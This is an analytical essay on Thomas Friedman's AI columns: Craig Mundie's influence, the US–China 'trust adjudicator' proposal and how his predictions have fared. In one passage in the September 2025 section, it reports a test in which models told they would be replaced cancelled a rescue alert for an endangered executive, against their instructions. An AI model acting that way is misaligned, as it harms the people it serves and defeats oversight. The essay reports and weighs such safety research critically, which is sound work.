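# Thomas Friedman on AI: the 2023 "Promethean moment" column, the later columns and how their predictions have fared

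## The March 2023 column and how Friedman's view of AI changed

Thomas L. Friedman is an American journalist who has written a foreign affairs column for The New York Times since 1995. He has won three Pulitzer Prizes, and his best-known book is *The World Is Flat*, about globalisation. He has written regularly about artificial intelligence (AI) since March 2023. He first described it as an invention on the scale of the printing press, and later as a danger that the United States and China will have to manage together.

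Much of this thinking came to Friedman through his friend Craig Mundie. He joined Microsoft in 1992, rose to chief research and strategy officer and retired in 2014. In 2024 Mundie published *Genesis*, a book on AI written with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and former secretary of state Henry Kissinger, who had died the year before. Mundie was also an early tester of GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, and that month he showed Friedman what it could do.

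### The demonstration

Friedman described the session in The New York Times' *Our New Promethean Moment* (2023), dated 21 March, which The Irish Times reprinted in full as *Everything, everywhere is going to change all at once* (2023). Mundie sits on the board of Planet Word, a language museum in Washington that Friedman's wife founded, and was preparing a briefing for his fellow board members, so the museum supplied the material for the test.

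Mundie first asked GPT-4 to summarise the museum and its mission in 400 words, then in 200, then in Arabic, then in Mandarin, then in English again as a Shakespearean sonnet. Finally, he asked for an abecedarian, a poem whose lines begin with successive letters of the alphabet. Each answer took seconds. Friedman quotes the first six lines of the poem, which start with the right letters and rhyme in pairs (though "tell" and "quill" only nearly rhyme). The third line, "Curious minds Planet flock to Word's embrace", has its words out of order. The Minnesota Star Tribune's copy of the column, Friedman's *I just saw AI magic, and it's the future* (2023), has the same mistake, so it was probably in the text the Times sent out. The printed version doesn't show whether GPT-4 or a human made the mistake.

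The session showed that a program could rewrite one short description almost instantly to a requested length, language or verse form, which was striking in March 2023. But all six tasks were variations on a single text, and none required the model to solve a problem, discover anything or act in the world. Friedman calls the first summary perfect, but he reports only the speed of the Arabic and Mandarin versions, not their quality.

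Friedman drew a far larger conclusion from the demonstration. He writes that he could barely sleep that night, and that he thought of Arthur C. Clarke's remark that advanced technology looks like magic and of the tornado in *The Wizard of Oz*. Mundie had told him what to expect before the demonstration began. He introduced GPT-4 as "mankind's greatest invention to date" and said that models of this kind would lead towards a form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Friedman decided afterwards that this had been an understatement. A sonnet about a museum isn't enough evidence for that conclusion, so the support has to come from the rest of the column.

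### From Prometheus to coalitions

Friedman uses "Promethean moment" to mean a time when new tools, ways of thinking or energy sources differ so much from the old ones that everything else has to change too, including how people work, learn, govern, cheat and fight wars. He lists the earlier ones of the past 600 years as the printing press, the scientific revolution, the agricultural and industrial revolutions combined, nuclear power, and personal computing with the internet. The list mixes single inventions with changes that took centuries, and he gives no test for what belongs on it, so it is hard to say what would not qualify.

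He then attributes the present moment to a "technology supercycle" rather than to any single invention. He describes it as a loop in which machines sense, digitise, process, learn, share and act, with AI helping at more and more of the steps, and says companies are putting it into cars, fridges, phones and fighter jets. This is a little inconsistent with the opening, in which one chatbot kept him awake, but it lets him use evidence from outside GPT-4.

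Friedman's evidence is AlphaFold, a system from Google's DeepMind laboratory that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Decades of experiments had established about 194,000 protein structures. In 2022 the AlphaFold database grew to more than 200 million predicted structures, a feat Friedman thought worthy of a Nobel Prize. This is the strongest evidence in the column, but AlphaFold is a different kind of system from ChatGPT, designed for a specific scientific problem. Friedman connects the two with "meta technology", a term from a 2021 Bipartisan Policy Center paper for tools that help find patterns in virtually every discipline. He writes that ChatGPT is another such tool but gives no example of it finding such a pattern, so the claim was speculative in March 2023.

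Friedman then turns to the dangers of AI, which he calls "dual use" because people can use it for good or harm. Nuclear energy is also dual use, but governments developed it and together built controls on its spread, which Friedman rates as imperfect "but not bad". AI is being developed by private companies for profit. Friedman cites Mundie, who asks how a country, or the world, can govern technologies that may be tools or weapons in every field, that companies control, and that grow more powerful every day.

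Friedman's own answer is to form "complex adaptive coalitions", in which business, government, social entrepreneurs, educators, moral philosophers and competing superpowers work out together how to get the best from AI and cushion the worst, since none of them can do it alone. He does not say who might convene such a coalition, what rule it should agree on first, or how to hold members to their commitments. He concedes that the timing is bad because great-power tensions are at their worst since the Cold War.

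Six weeks later he took up regulation directly. Friedman (2023), in *We Are Opening the Lids on Two Giant Pandora's Boxes*, pairs AI with climate change as two things people have opened without knowing what will come out. His model of failure is social media, where lawmakers and companies noticed the damage too late. He wants some regulation of AI, introduced "carefully and iteratively", and he explains why one size will not fit all by showing that each worry points to a different policy:

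- People who fear that China will win the race in AI want to speed American work up.
- People who want AI to be democratic may want to publish the code, but then the Islamic State can use it too, which calls for something like arms control.
- Those who worry about discrimination and privacy want rules now, while those who look forward to the productivity gains need to plan for the paralegals and translators who lose their jobs.
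- Anyone who thinks AI will become superintelligent and set its own goals wants to stop it immediately.

The list is good, and clearer than anything in the March column. Friedman takes the last worry seriously enough to mention that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, had just left Google to speak freely about the risks. But he doesn't choose between the policies. He says that government regulation alone will not save anyone, and that the golden rule has to spread as widely as the technology.

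### What he thought before 2023

Friedman had used most of this vocabulary before. In a January 2017 talk on his book *Thank You for Being Late* (2016), transcribed in Carnegie Council's *Thank You for Being Late* (2017), he argued that globalisation, climate change and computing power were all accelerating at once. He also said that 2007, the year of the iPhone, might come to rank as the greatest technological turning point since Gutenberg. He repeated the comparison in a filmed conversation with James Manyika, then chairman of the McKinsey Global Institute, from McKinsey's series *The world's gone from flat to fast to deep*. "We're at a Gutenberg moment," he told Manyika in the part that McKinsey transcribed, comparing the printing press to the internet, big data and AI together. He had therefore announced a new Gutenberg moment at least twice before he saw GPT-4. The printing-press comparison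 reflects his general view of technology more than what Mundie showed him that day, though Friedman could fairly reply that GPT-4 is the latest stage of one long acceleration.

The poem, too, had a precedent. *From Hands to Heads to Hearts* (Friedman, 2017) opens with the news that software has started writing poetry, and later says that machines are "starting to outthink us". Its conclusion is cheerful. Friedman and Dov Seidman, who advises companies on ethics, predict an economy in which people earn their living through compassion and trust, and Friedman recommends jobs that combine technical skill with empathy.

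Friedman's main concern with AI in those years was work. In the 2016 book, he wrote that robots "are not destined to take all the jobs", provided that schools and employers changed fast enough, according to extracts in Service Science's *Book: Friedman's "Thank-you for being late"*. His slogan was to turn AI into IA, meaning intelligent assistance, assistants and algorithms that help people keep up. But VentureBeat's *New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman tells us how to live in accelerated times* reports that when he was asked on stage whether he worried about AI taking jobs, such as those of millions of grocery cashiers, he said he did.

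Picciano's *Thomas Friedman on Artificial Intelligence* quotes at length a 2019 column from Bangalore that is the best single measure of how much Friedman's view later changed. Friedman visited a customer-service company whose chatbot could handle between 20 and 50 per cent of queries before a human had to step in, and the company was aiming for 80 per cent. He watched trainees compete to spot the moment when the bot lost track of the conversation. He worried that such software would take the jobs of Indians with only a high-school education, but nothing in the passage suggests a threat to civilisation.

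Friedman's alarm also predates March 2023, which complicates any account of a conversion that month. In the 2017 talk he said that humans had become "God-like", that a single person might soon be able to kill everyone, and that the golden rule therefore had to scale. According to a passage in the book, society needs ten to fifteen years to understand a technology and write rules for it, but the technology comes and goes in five to seven. In February 2019 he publicly interviewed Kissinger about Kissinger's essay on how unprepared society was for AI (Wladawsky-Berger, 2019). In *Warning! Everything Is Going Deep* (2019), a column from early that year reprinted by Pulse Nigeria, he discussed faked voices and videos and complained that neither regulation nor ethics had kept up. The column also contains the line about bad guys being early adopters that he used again in May 2023.

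Friedman did change his view of where the danger lay. Before 2023 he treated AI as one part of a larger acceleration, and he feared the terrorists, hackers and swindlers who would have better tools. From May 2023 he also worried about the machines' own goals, and by the following year this was among his main worries. In *A Harris Presidency Is the Only Way to Stay Ahead of A.I.*, Friedman (2024) expects AGI within about four years and asks how to keep superintelligent machines, meaning machines more capable than any human, aligned with human interests. His proposed remedy also expanded, from strong families and healthy communities that would instill the golden rule in 2017 to a global coalition, assembled by the next American president, and moral values in "every smart machine's DNA" in 2024. The quoted phrase is from Mundie, who later developed the idea into a proposal for a "trust adjudicator"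 inside every AI system.

Friedman's idea of "complex adaptive coalitions" moved furthest from its original use. He was using the phrase by 2018 for civic groups in places like Lancaster, Pennsylvania, and he explained it to Martin Reeves of the Boston Consulting Group at Davos in January 2020. Reeves's *From Binary to Quantum—in Politics* describes such a coalition forming when a struggling town's businesses, schools, charities and local government meet, set party politics aside and consider only what works. Friedman took the model from ecosystems. He said small towns managed it and national parties did not because the parties had "oil", his word for any easy resource that lets its owner put off adapting, and towns had none. In 2023 he extended the idea to superpowers and technology companies without revisiting the condition that members lack "oil". By his 2020 reasoning, they should be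 among the least promising members, since few organisations have more of it. A shared emergency might make up for this, and his later argument about China depends on that possibility.

### The complaint about vagueness, and about Mundie

Critics first attacked the March column's vagueness. Jacobin's *ChatGPT Will Never Replace Thomas Friedman* (2023) called it perhaps the most Friedmanesque column ever written, and described his recurring big idea as the claim that "profound, revolutionary, and vaguely defined things" keep happening faster. In *Regular Old Intelligence is Sufficient*, the environmental writer Bill McKibben cited the "Promethean" verdict as an example of glib commentary. The charge of vagueness is fair to the coalitions but less fair to the May column, where the conflicts between policies are quite specific.

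The complaint about sources is more serious. In September 2025 the cognitive scientist Melanie Mitchell responded to Friedman's newer columns in a newsletter essay, "Magical Thinking on AI". According to The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI*, Mitchell objected that much of the argument relies on Mundie's comments and on media reports, and that training data explains some of the feats described, such as an AI "teaching itself" a new language. In May 2023 Friedman had reported a milder version of the language claim that still mentioned the training data. It came from Manyika, who had by then moved to Google and said that engineers could show a model a few examples of a rare language and it would go on to do much more.

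flyingpenguin's 2026 blog post, *Existential AI Threat Friedman Warns About is Craig Mundie*, is much harsher. It says that Friedman has called Mundie his "technology tutor" for over a decade, that a pupil who needs a tutor can't judge the tutor, and that Friedman's column that year on Anthropic's Claude Mythos model cited no technical source besides Mundie. Much of the post lists Mundie's failed products at Microsoft, including Windows CE and WebTV. The list is weak evidence, because someone who was wrong about interactive television can still be right about language models. The argument about relying on a tutor is better, because Friedman has no obvious way to notice when Mundie is wrong.

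Friedman only partly disclosed Mundie's present interests, which matter more than his old products. In the March 2023 column, he said that Mundie once worked for Microsoft, tested GPT-4 early and sits on the board of Friedman's wife's museum. He did not mention that Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, whose product Mundie was praising. In October 2024 Friedman added that Mundie "still advises" Microsoft, that Mundie's "tutorials" had helped him while he was writing a book, and that Mundie had a book of his own about to appear. *Craig Mundie*, an undated biography from his publisher, Hachette Book Group, says that he advises Microsoft on quantum computing and cybersecurity, and that he also invests in and advises young companies in AI and other fields. Neither column mentions those investments, though some of them may be more recent. The investments don't show that Mundie's judgement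 is biased, and someone with money in AI start-ups has no obvious motive to call for strict controls on AI. But Friedman should still have disclosed such interests, because the column rests on one man's assessment.

Friedman has more than one source on AI, but the circle is small. For AlphaFold he used his Times colleague Cade Metz and Science News. The May 2023 column quotes Seidman, Manyika and Hinton, but not Mundie, and the 2024 column adds Tony Blair. Seidman also sits on the Planet Word board, as Friedman discloses. Manyika ran Google's research and its technology and society team when Friedman asked him about AI's promise and risks. The two had been talking in public for years, and Google's *A conversation with Thomas Friedman about AI* is the company's account of one such exchange. Hinton, the only one of them who had just given up a position in the industry, was more worried than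 the others. Friedman quotes no one in these three columns who thinks the technology amounts to less than he believes.

Mundie's influence has lasted. In 2025, Friedman chose a term Mundie had coined as his name for the present epoch (Bownds, 2025).

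## Friedman's case for US–China cooperation and the checking system proposed for it

Friedman had hoped that rival superpowers would govern AI together, and from December 2024 he argued specifically for cooperation between the United States and China. In *What I Learned Most From My Trip to China*, he proposed a new version of the Shanghai Communiqué, the 1972 statement in which Richard Nixon's administration and Mao Zedong's government set terms for repairing relations. The two countries' common enemy then was the Soviet Union. Friedman said it was now disorder, by which he mostly meant failing states. He listed AI as one of three problems they shared. He already wanted all AI systems to contain algorithms that would stop criminals from using them destructively and stop the systems from turning on their makers. As a first step he pointed to a statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans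 must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. American officials told him that its 17 words took months to negotiate, a long time for a rule that required little of either side.

In March 2025 Friedman wrote that AI alone was reason enough for Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to meet "like, tomorrow". The column, which the Oman Observer reprinted as *Create a global architecture of trust, governance over AI* (2025), introduced two ideas that he kept in later columns. The first is that cooperation on AI will do for the world what Soviet-American arms control has done since the 1970s. The second is that without common standards of trust, trade between the US and China will shrink to soybeans for soy sauce.

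Friedman's September 2025 column added a mechanism to his case for cooperation, and in May 2026 he narrowed the task to cyberattacks. By September 2026 he sounded more anxious. In *Controlar la IA es ahora más importante que la rivalidad* (2026), a column La Nación published in Spanish, Friedman urged Trump and Xi to cooperate before a crisis forced them to act too late. The column opens with Trump's 2020 prediction that the coronavirus would miraculously disappear by April. Later that month, Friedman wrote that Trump and his party "had better pray" that no destructive AI event arrived before the midterm elections, in a passage quoted in Raw Story's *Trump’s ‘unrestrained ignorance’ is leaving Americans exposed to new 'viruses'* (2026).

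### The argument of September 2025

Friedman, in *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, predicted that AI would make the two countries compete fiercely and also cooperate more deeply than they ever had. "They will have no choice," he wrote. He says that he relied heavily on Mundie and counts him as a partner in forming the thesis. The column wanders, but its reasoning comes to six steps:

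1. AI is entering every product. Friedman compares it to steam, and expects it in watches, toasters, cars and pacemakers that are always connected and always collecting data.
2. AI may act by itself, which makes it what Friedman calls the first "quadruple-use" technology.
3. Private companies are spreading it to everyone, and they answer to shareholders, customers and sometimes open-source communities.
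4. Countries won't buy products they don't trust. Once everything gathers data, everything becomes like TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app that Trump tried to force into a sale in 2020.
5. Both governments face the same thieves, hackers and terrorists, who will do serious damage long before the two countries get around to fighting each other.
6. So the two governments must cooperate on safety while they compete for the lead.

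Friedman calls AI "quadruple use" because people can use it for good or harm, as with dual-use tools, but an AI robot may also decide for itself whether to mow the lawn or tear it up. He cites a Bloomberg account of a test that researchers working with Anthropic ran on leading AI models. They told the models that an executive was about to replace them, and then that the executive lay unconscious in a server room with lethal oxygen and temperature levels. The models could cancel the rescue alert, though their instructions allowed this only for false alarms. More than half cancelled it. The test is good evidence that a model can make a harmful choice against its instructions, which is enough to support the idea of "quadruple use". It is weaker evidence for Friedman's conclusion that models are "getting better at scheming against us", because one invented emergency can't establish a trend.

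Friedman proposes one device to address two separate reasons for cooperation, trade and crime. Trade requires each government to have assurance about the other if, for example, Americans worry that Beijing will spy on them through a toaster. On crime, the two governments share an interest in keeping dangerous tools away from other people, such as a terrorist with a laptop.

### What the trust adjudicator would do

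Mundie calls the device a "trust adjudicator". The United States, China and any other willing country would build it together and install it in every AI system. It would check each action before the system carried it out, whether a person or the system itself had initiated it. Friedman compares human oversight of AI to "asking a dog to regulate the New York Stock Exchange", and Mundie wants software to do the checking because he thinks people would be too slow.

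Friedman's running example is a Chinese hip implant, the most highly rated in the world, whose AI learns how its owner moves and adjusts the joint in real time. He would refuse it unless the two countries had agreed on a common ethical design for such devices. He never shows how the adjudicator would judge one of the implant's decisions, but his rules are clear enough to work through a case. Suppose a patient in Ohio has an implant that is about to send a week of movement data to its manufacturer in China to improve the algorithm.

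The adjudicator would pause the transfer and check written law first. Friedman wants AI to obey the rules of its host country wherever its makers are, so American law would apply here. If that law requires the patient's consent and the patient hasn't given it, the adjudicator would keep the data in the hip.

Suppose instead that no law covers movement data from implants. The adjudicator would then rely on "doxa", a Greek word for the beliefs a community shares, such as honesty, fairness, respect for human life and the golden rule. It would have to check whether the company had told the patient plainly what it collects, and whether the company's engineers would accept the same treatment. If the answers were good enough, the adjudicator would allow the implant to send the data. The implant would also make countless smaller decisions about stride and balance, and the adjudicator would have to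 rule on each one quickly enough to keep the patient from falling.

Mundie suggests using fables to teach machines doxa. About six months before the column, he and some colleagues used 200 fables from two countries to train a large language model in rudimentary moral reasoning. Mundie said the experiment was small but showed promise. Friedman doesn't name the colleagues, the countries or the model, and he doesn't describe a test or give a result. Most importantly, he reports no comparison of the model before and after the training. Without one, nobody can tell what the 200 fables added, because the text that large language models learn from usually includes Aesop and a good deal of commentary on Aesop.

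Mundie proposes three working groups to build the system, modeled on nuclear negotiations with the Soviet Union. One would work out how to apply the trust evaluation across different models and platforms. Another would draft the laws and regulations for adopting it, and a third would handle diplomacy, including protecting members from countries that stay out. Washington and Beijing would then announce a "zone of trusted AI", and anyone who wanted to trade with them, connect with them or link to their AI systems would have to comply. Exporters would have a strong reason to join, but losing market access would not affect the terrorists and drug gangs Friedman expects to do damage first, because they don't seek it.

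### Where the design is incomplete

Friedman expects the legal test to be uncontroversial because every country forbids murder, theft and fraud. But once the implant's data reaches a server in China, Chinese law applies under the host-country rule. If that law required the company to give the data to the authorities, the adjudicator on the server would have to allow it. Every component would have worked as designed, yet the result would be what worried Trump about TikTok. Friedman says that neither country would have to adopt the other's laws. That makes the negotiations easier, but it means the adjudicator has to resolve the conflict between those laws. It can't do so by relying on doxa, which Friedman defines as belief within a community but uses as a universal standard, because communities disagree about questions like how much privacy a patient should give up for the public good.

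Friedman doesn't say who would inspect the adjudicator. Anyone who fears hidden code in a Chinese-made hip implant has the same reason to fear it in an adjudicator that Chinese engineers helped to write, and people in China could have the same worry about the American contribution. Inspectors would have to establish that the software behaves identically in every product and after every update, which would probably require close access to systems that both countries guard.

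Open-weight models would be even harder to control this way, because their makers publish the trained parameters and anyone with suitable hardware can alter the model and remove its checks. Friedman warns that a malicious group could use open-source models to poison a region's seeds, but the adjudicator would stop such a group only if the group left it installed. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, rejected requests to make bioweapons less reliably than American models did.

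The design also assumes that one AI can judge another. This may be workable, since checking a proposed action is often easier than thinking it up, and a checker with a single task can be simpler than the system it checks. But Mundie's fables went into a language model, and Friedman writes that we don't fully understand how such systems work. Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, had replied to the March 2025 column with *Can U.S. and China Rebuild Trust on AI?* (2025), which lists hallucinations (confident falsehoods) and black boxes (systems whose workings nobody can follow) among AI's unsolved problems. An adjudicator that used the same technology would probably have both problems, and a mistaken refusal could stop a pacemaker. Friedman concedes that the project "may be impossible" because the machines may already be able to elude ethical controls, and he invites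 better ideas.

### The narrower plan of May 2026

*The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe* (The New York Times, 2026) presents Friedman's next plan, which leaves out the adjudicator. It appeared a week before a Trump–Xi summit, when Anthropic and OpenAI had just limited the release of models that were unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Friedman quotes Mundie's argument that the United States and China have long planted malware in each other's networks, but each knew that if it switched off the other's electricity, it could lose its own. That threat would not deter a small group with a laptop and one of the new models, because the group has no grid to lose. Since American and Chinese companies were the first to make such models, Mundie said, the two countries must take the lead in controlling their distribution and building defences in case they leak.

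Friedman wants the two governments to work with what he calls the "I7": Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance. This is a better proposal than the adjudicator because the two governments don't need a shared moral code to want their power stations to keep running. It also names its members, unlike the coalitions he proposed in 2023. But Friedman doesn't say what the companies would do, for instance whether they would delay releases or warn each other about flaws. The list also leaves out Moonshot, the company that makes Kimi, and any company outside the seven that published a capable enough model could undo what the seven had agreed.

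### From "need to" to "no choice"

The United States and China might not cooperate even if they need to. In the May 2026 column, Friedman lists climate change, pandemics, migration and the spread of nuclear weapons among the problems that no state can escape alone. He admits that governments have postponed many of them or got by with limited collaboration, though he argues that AI-enabled cyberattacks allow no delay. That urgency makes an agreement more valuable, but it also leaves less time to negotiate one.

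Friedman says that if the two countries fail to agree, they will drift into "digital autarky", with each nation behind its own wall. That would be expensive, but governments can choose it. In Friedman's own TikTok example, Trump demanded a sale or a ban without waiting for a joint framework. A patient who distrusts a Chinese hip implant can also buy a slightly worse one from somewhere else.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, make a more careful version of the "no choice" argument, that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each state. That depends on what each side wants most. If each side's first choice is for both to hold back, they mainly need reassurance. But if each would most like to race while the other holds back, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both may race even though both would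 prefer a joint halt to a race. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, recommends shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would give each side confidence in the other's restraint without requiring trust. Friedman leaves this kind of checking to the working groups, but restraint may not be rational without it.

The history of nuclear arms control supports Friedman's case less than he suggests. The shared danger did lead to limits, but the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements limiting strategic weapons only in 1972, 23 years after the first Soviet bomb test and a decade after the Cuban missile crisis nearly led to nuclear war. Friedman himself gives the main reason to expect more trouble this time, which is that private companies are spreading the technology. MacCarthy and Schonander, who favour talks, think the comparison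 is inexact but instructive. They note that Americans and Soviets worked together on methods of verification, such as satellite monitoring and on-site inspection, and suggest that Americans and Chinese could now exchange methods of testing whether models help people make biological or chemical weapons. This is a useful lesson from the Cold War, but such exchanges would be a much smaller project than building a checking system into every device.

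The comparison with Nixon and Mao is weaker. Their common enemy was the Soviet Union, which they could oppose without restraining their own industries. Mundie says the common problem is now "a technology", but both governments want more of that technology, and their own companies make it.

### The case for staying ahead, and the smaller agendas

Friedman anticipates the main objection by imagining a reader who tells him that America needs to beat China to superintelligence, not slow down to write rules with it. A year later, the Washington Post columnist Marc Thiessen made that case in *The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026), arguing that the real threat is that Americans will panic, slow down and lose the race. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could have caught up by building more. A country that falls behind in AI may be unable to catch up,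 because better AI helps to build better AI, so the leader's models would improve faster than the follower's and the gap would never close. Thiessen takes this point from Chris Brose, the president of Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons and so has an interest in the race. Politicians of both parties talk in similar terms. Elgan (2026), in *Let’s compete with China on AI social impact*, quotes Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" and a similar statement by the Democratic senator Chris Coons.

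Friedman has no good reply to this, because he accepts that the first country to reach superintelligence will gain extraordinary economic and military advantages. Elgan's better reply is that China quickly picks up American advances through open models, hiring, theft and distillation (training one model on another's answers). If so, a lead is hard to keep, and neither country is likely to fall behind permanently. Thiessen also argues against a freeze on development, which Friedman does not propose, though a mandatory check on every action would surely cause some delay.

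The argument about permanent leads also applies to China, where it is a bigger problem for Friedman's case. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently second. The consultancy Enodo Economics, in *Everyone Is Watching the Wrong AI Race*, accepts that both countries want to keep the most dangerous tools from non-state actors, but says any binding rule would lock in one country's lead. The shared danger gives both countries a reason to agree, but they would still have to settle what each gives up.

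Xiao (2026), in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* ("China and the US should jointly advance AI safety"), calls dialogue a strategic necessity that cannot end the competition but can keep it from causing a crisis. Xiao agrees with Friedman that cooperation is necessary and urgent, but is much less sure that the necessary trust exists. Xiao defines trust as credibility, predictability and reliability, and argues that mutual suspicion has ruined credibility and that Trump's early second-term foreign policy made predictability scarce. At official talks in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans focused on safety and Chinese misuse of AI, while the Chinese side stressed development, objected to American trade restrictions and wanted the United Nations to lead. Xiao proposes that each country define the sensitive areas where it cannot cooperate, avoid continually expanding them, and begin elsewhere with exchanges on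 safety principles and good practice. Trust would grow slowly through this work, whereas Friedman's adjudicator would need a great deal of trust from the start.

Some American advocates of talks have reached a similar position. Gewirtz and Sheehan write in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (2026) that the two countries aren't ready to slow down but still have plenty to talk about. MacCarthy and Schonander endorse a short list of measures from Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, none of which requires a common morality or a new component in every device: official channels for discussing AI risk, non-binding safety guidelines, and some sharing of information about misuse and incidents.

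China may be willing to take part. Mundie, who belongs to a dialogue of American and Chinese experts, told Friedman that the Chinese often seem far more worried about AI than American industry or government. MacCarthy and Schonander cite firmer evidence from Sheehan, who noted that a Chinese technical advisory committee had published a realistic assessment of weaknesses in Chinese models. But Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country. Thorbecke therefore wants to keep the talks separate from economic competition. Friedman links the two, because lost trade is his main reason for an agreement and the only penalty he proposes for breaking it is exclusion from trade.

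## Predictions about AI's abilities, Chinese AI and misuse

A prediction can be scored only if it specifies an event and a period, and Friedman often supplies neither. In September 2025 he put the world's technological temperature at 211.9 degrees Fahrenheit, a tenth of a degree short of the point where water boils and intelligence "filters into everything". Despite the precise figure, he doesn't say when the last tenth of a degree will come or how anyone would notice, so no observation could prove him wrong.

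A claim that specifies an event and a period gets one of four verdicts: borne out, partly borne out, wrong, or too early (its time hasn't run out or the decisive evidence doesn't exist yet). Anything else is too vague to check. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude most of what Friedman wrote, so it has two allowances: "soon" counts as two years, and a claim about what something will be like, such as that Chinese AI will be censored, needs no deadline because anyone can check it once the thing exists. The verdicts reflect the evidence up to early December 2026.

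| Date | Speaker | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Mundie | Language models will steadily improve and lead "toward a form of artificial general intelligence" | Borne out on improvement; "toward" is too vague to check |
| March 2023 | Friedman | AlphaFold's work, if a human had done it, "would be worthy of a Nobel Prize" | Too vague to check (praise, with no event predicted) |
| April 2023 | Friedman | AI that is always working out what to censor "will be less productive" | Wrong |
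| October 2024 | Friedman | AGI is "likely to emerge in the next four years" | Too early |
| March 2025 | Kevin Roose, quoted by Friedman | AGI will come "probably in 2026 or 2027" | Too early |
| March 2025 | Mundie | A "super intelligent machine" will probably exist before Trump's presidency ends | Too early |
| September 2025 | Friedman | Without a US–China agreement, AI is "certain to produce super-empowered thieves", hackers, terrorists and others | Partly borne out |
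| September 2025 | Friedman | These people will destabilise both countries long before the two fight a war | Too early |
| April 2026 | Mundie | The world is about to see "complete democratisation of cyberattack capabilities" | Partly borne out |
| May 2026 | Friedman | Other US models, such as Google's Gemini, will match the hacking powers of the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models | Partly borne out |
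| May 2026 | Friedman | Chinese models will "soon" match them too | Too early |
| May 2026 | Friedman | "Two guys in a cave with a laptop" could attack any society's critical infrastructure | Too vague to check |

### Progress and the date of AGI

Mundie's forecast that AI would improve steadily was a safe one, and it turned out to be too modest. When the research group Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath mathematics benchmark in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 per cent. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version of that tier in September 2026 and solved the last problem in it that no earlier model had solved.

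Epoch AI got different results when it tested models on ordinary office work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. A system can evidently excel at very hard problems with definite answers and still fall short at work that requires judging what matters.

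That gap makes it hard to put a date on AGI, and Friedman's definition has changed. In October 2024 he expected a system that had mastered physics, medicine, Shakespeare and much else "better than any human ever could". By March 2025, in the column that the Oman Observer reprinted, AGI had to master these fields only as well as the smartest humans, but also reason across them. The second standard is lower but still very high, and the models that Epoch AI tested don't appear to meet it.

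The March 2025 column gives the earliest date, but Friedman took it from Roose, a Times technology writer, who thought AGI might even arrive in 2025. Friedman's own estimates were looser. In October 2024 he gave four years, and shortly before Trump's second term he wrote that AGI "is probably coming on Trump's watch", as Raw Story's *'History will not look kindly'* reports. Roose's period runs to the end of 2027, Friedman's first one to October 2028, and the two tied to Trump's presidency to January 2029. None of these dates looks unusual now. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports experts saying in November that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

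Friedman's AlphaFold remark praised the work but didn't predict that anyone would win a Nobel Prize for it. It looks like his best call because two of the system's makers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. His wording ("for a human") suggests that he thought the program deserved the credit. He mentioned the award in a parenthesis in October 2024 and claimed no foresight.

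### The clearest failure: censorship and Chinese AI

Friedman visited Beijing in the spring of 2023 and reported that April on a story going round the city that people were getting ChatGPT to do their ideology homework for the local Communist Party cell. He argued that China had taken an early lead in facial recognition and health records because privacy rules put almost no limit on the data its government could collect. He expected generative AI to be harder for China, which would have to restrict what citizens could ask and what the computer could answer. A system always trying to work out "what to censor, where to censor and whom to censor" would, he thought, be less productive.

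Friedman treats censorship as a hindrance to everything a language model does, but most of a model's productive work, such as writing code or summarising contracts, has nothing to do with censored subjects like Tiananmen Square. His argument was still plausible at the time. OpenAI had just surprised many people, and a Chinese political scientist told Friedman that ChatGPT had led some people to ask whether the United States was rising again as it had in the 1990s.

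Chinese models have since done far better than the argument implies. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led all open-weight models on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. That put it ahead of every open-weight model from countries without such censorship. The best American models, which are closed, remain some months ahead. Censorship may account for a little of that gap, but American controls on chip exports are a more obvious cause, and the size of the gap can't show how much each contributes.

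Moonshot also provided a rough test of how much leaving a subject out of training weakens a model. It removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi's training to limit misuse, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent, as The Next Web reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). That drop was several times smaller than the improvement over the previous Kimi, which had scored 33 per cent. The comparison with political censorship is only suggestive, because censorship covers other topics and may work by other methods. Still, censoring material about 1989 seems unlikely to harm a model's programming more than removing material on cyberattacks harmed its hacking.

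Friedman was right in the narrow sense that a censored chatbot is less useful to someone who asks about censored topics, but that was already true in 2023 and did not need to be predicted.

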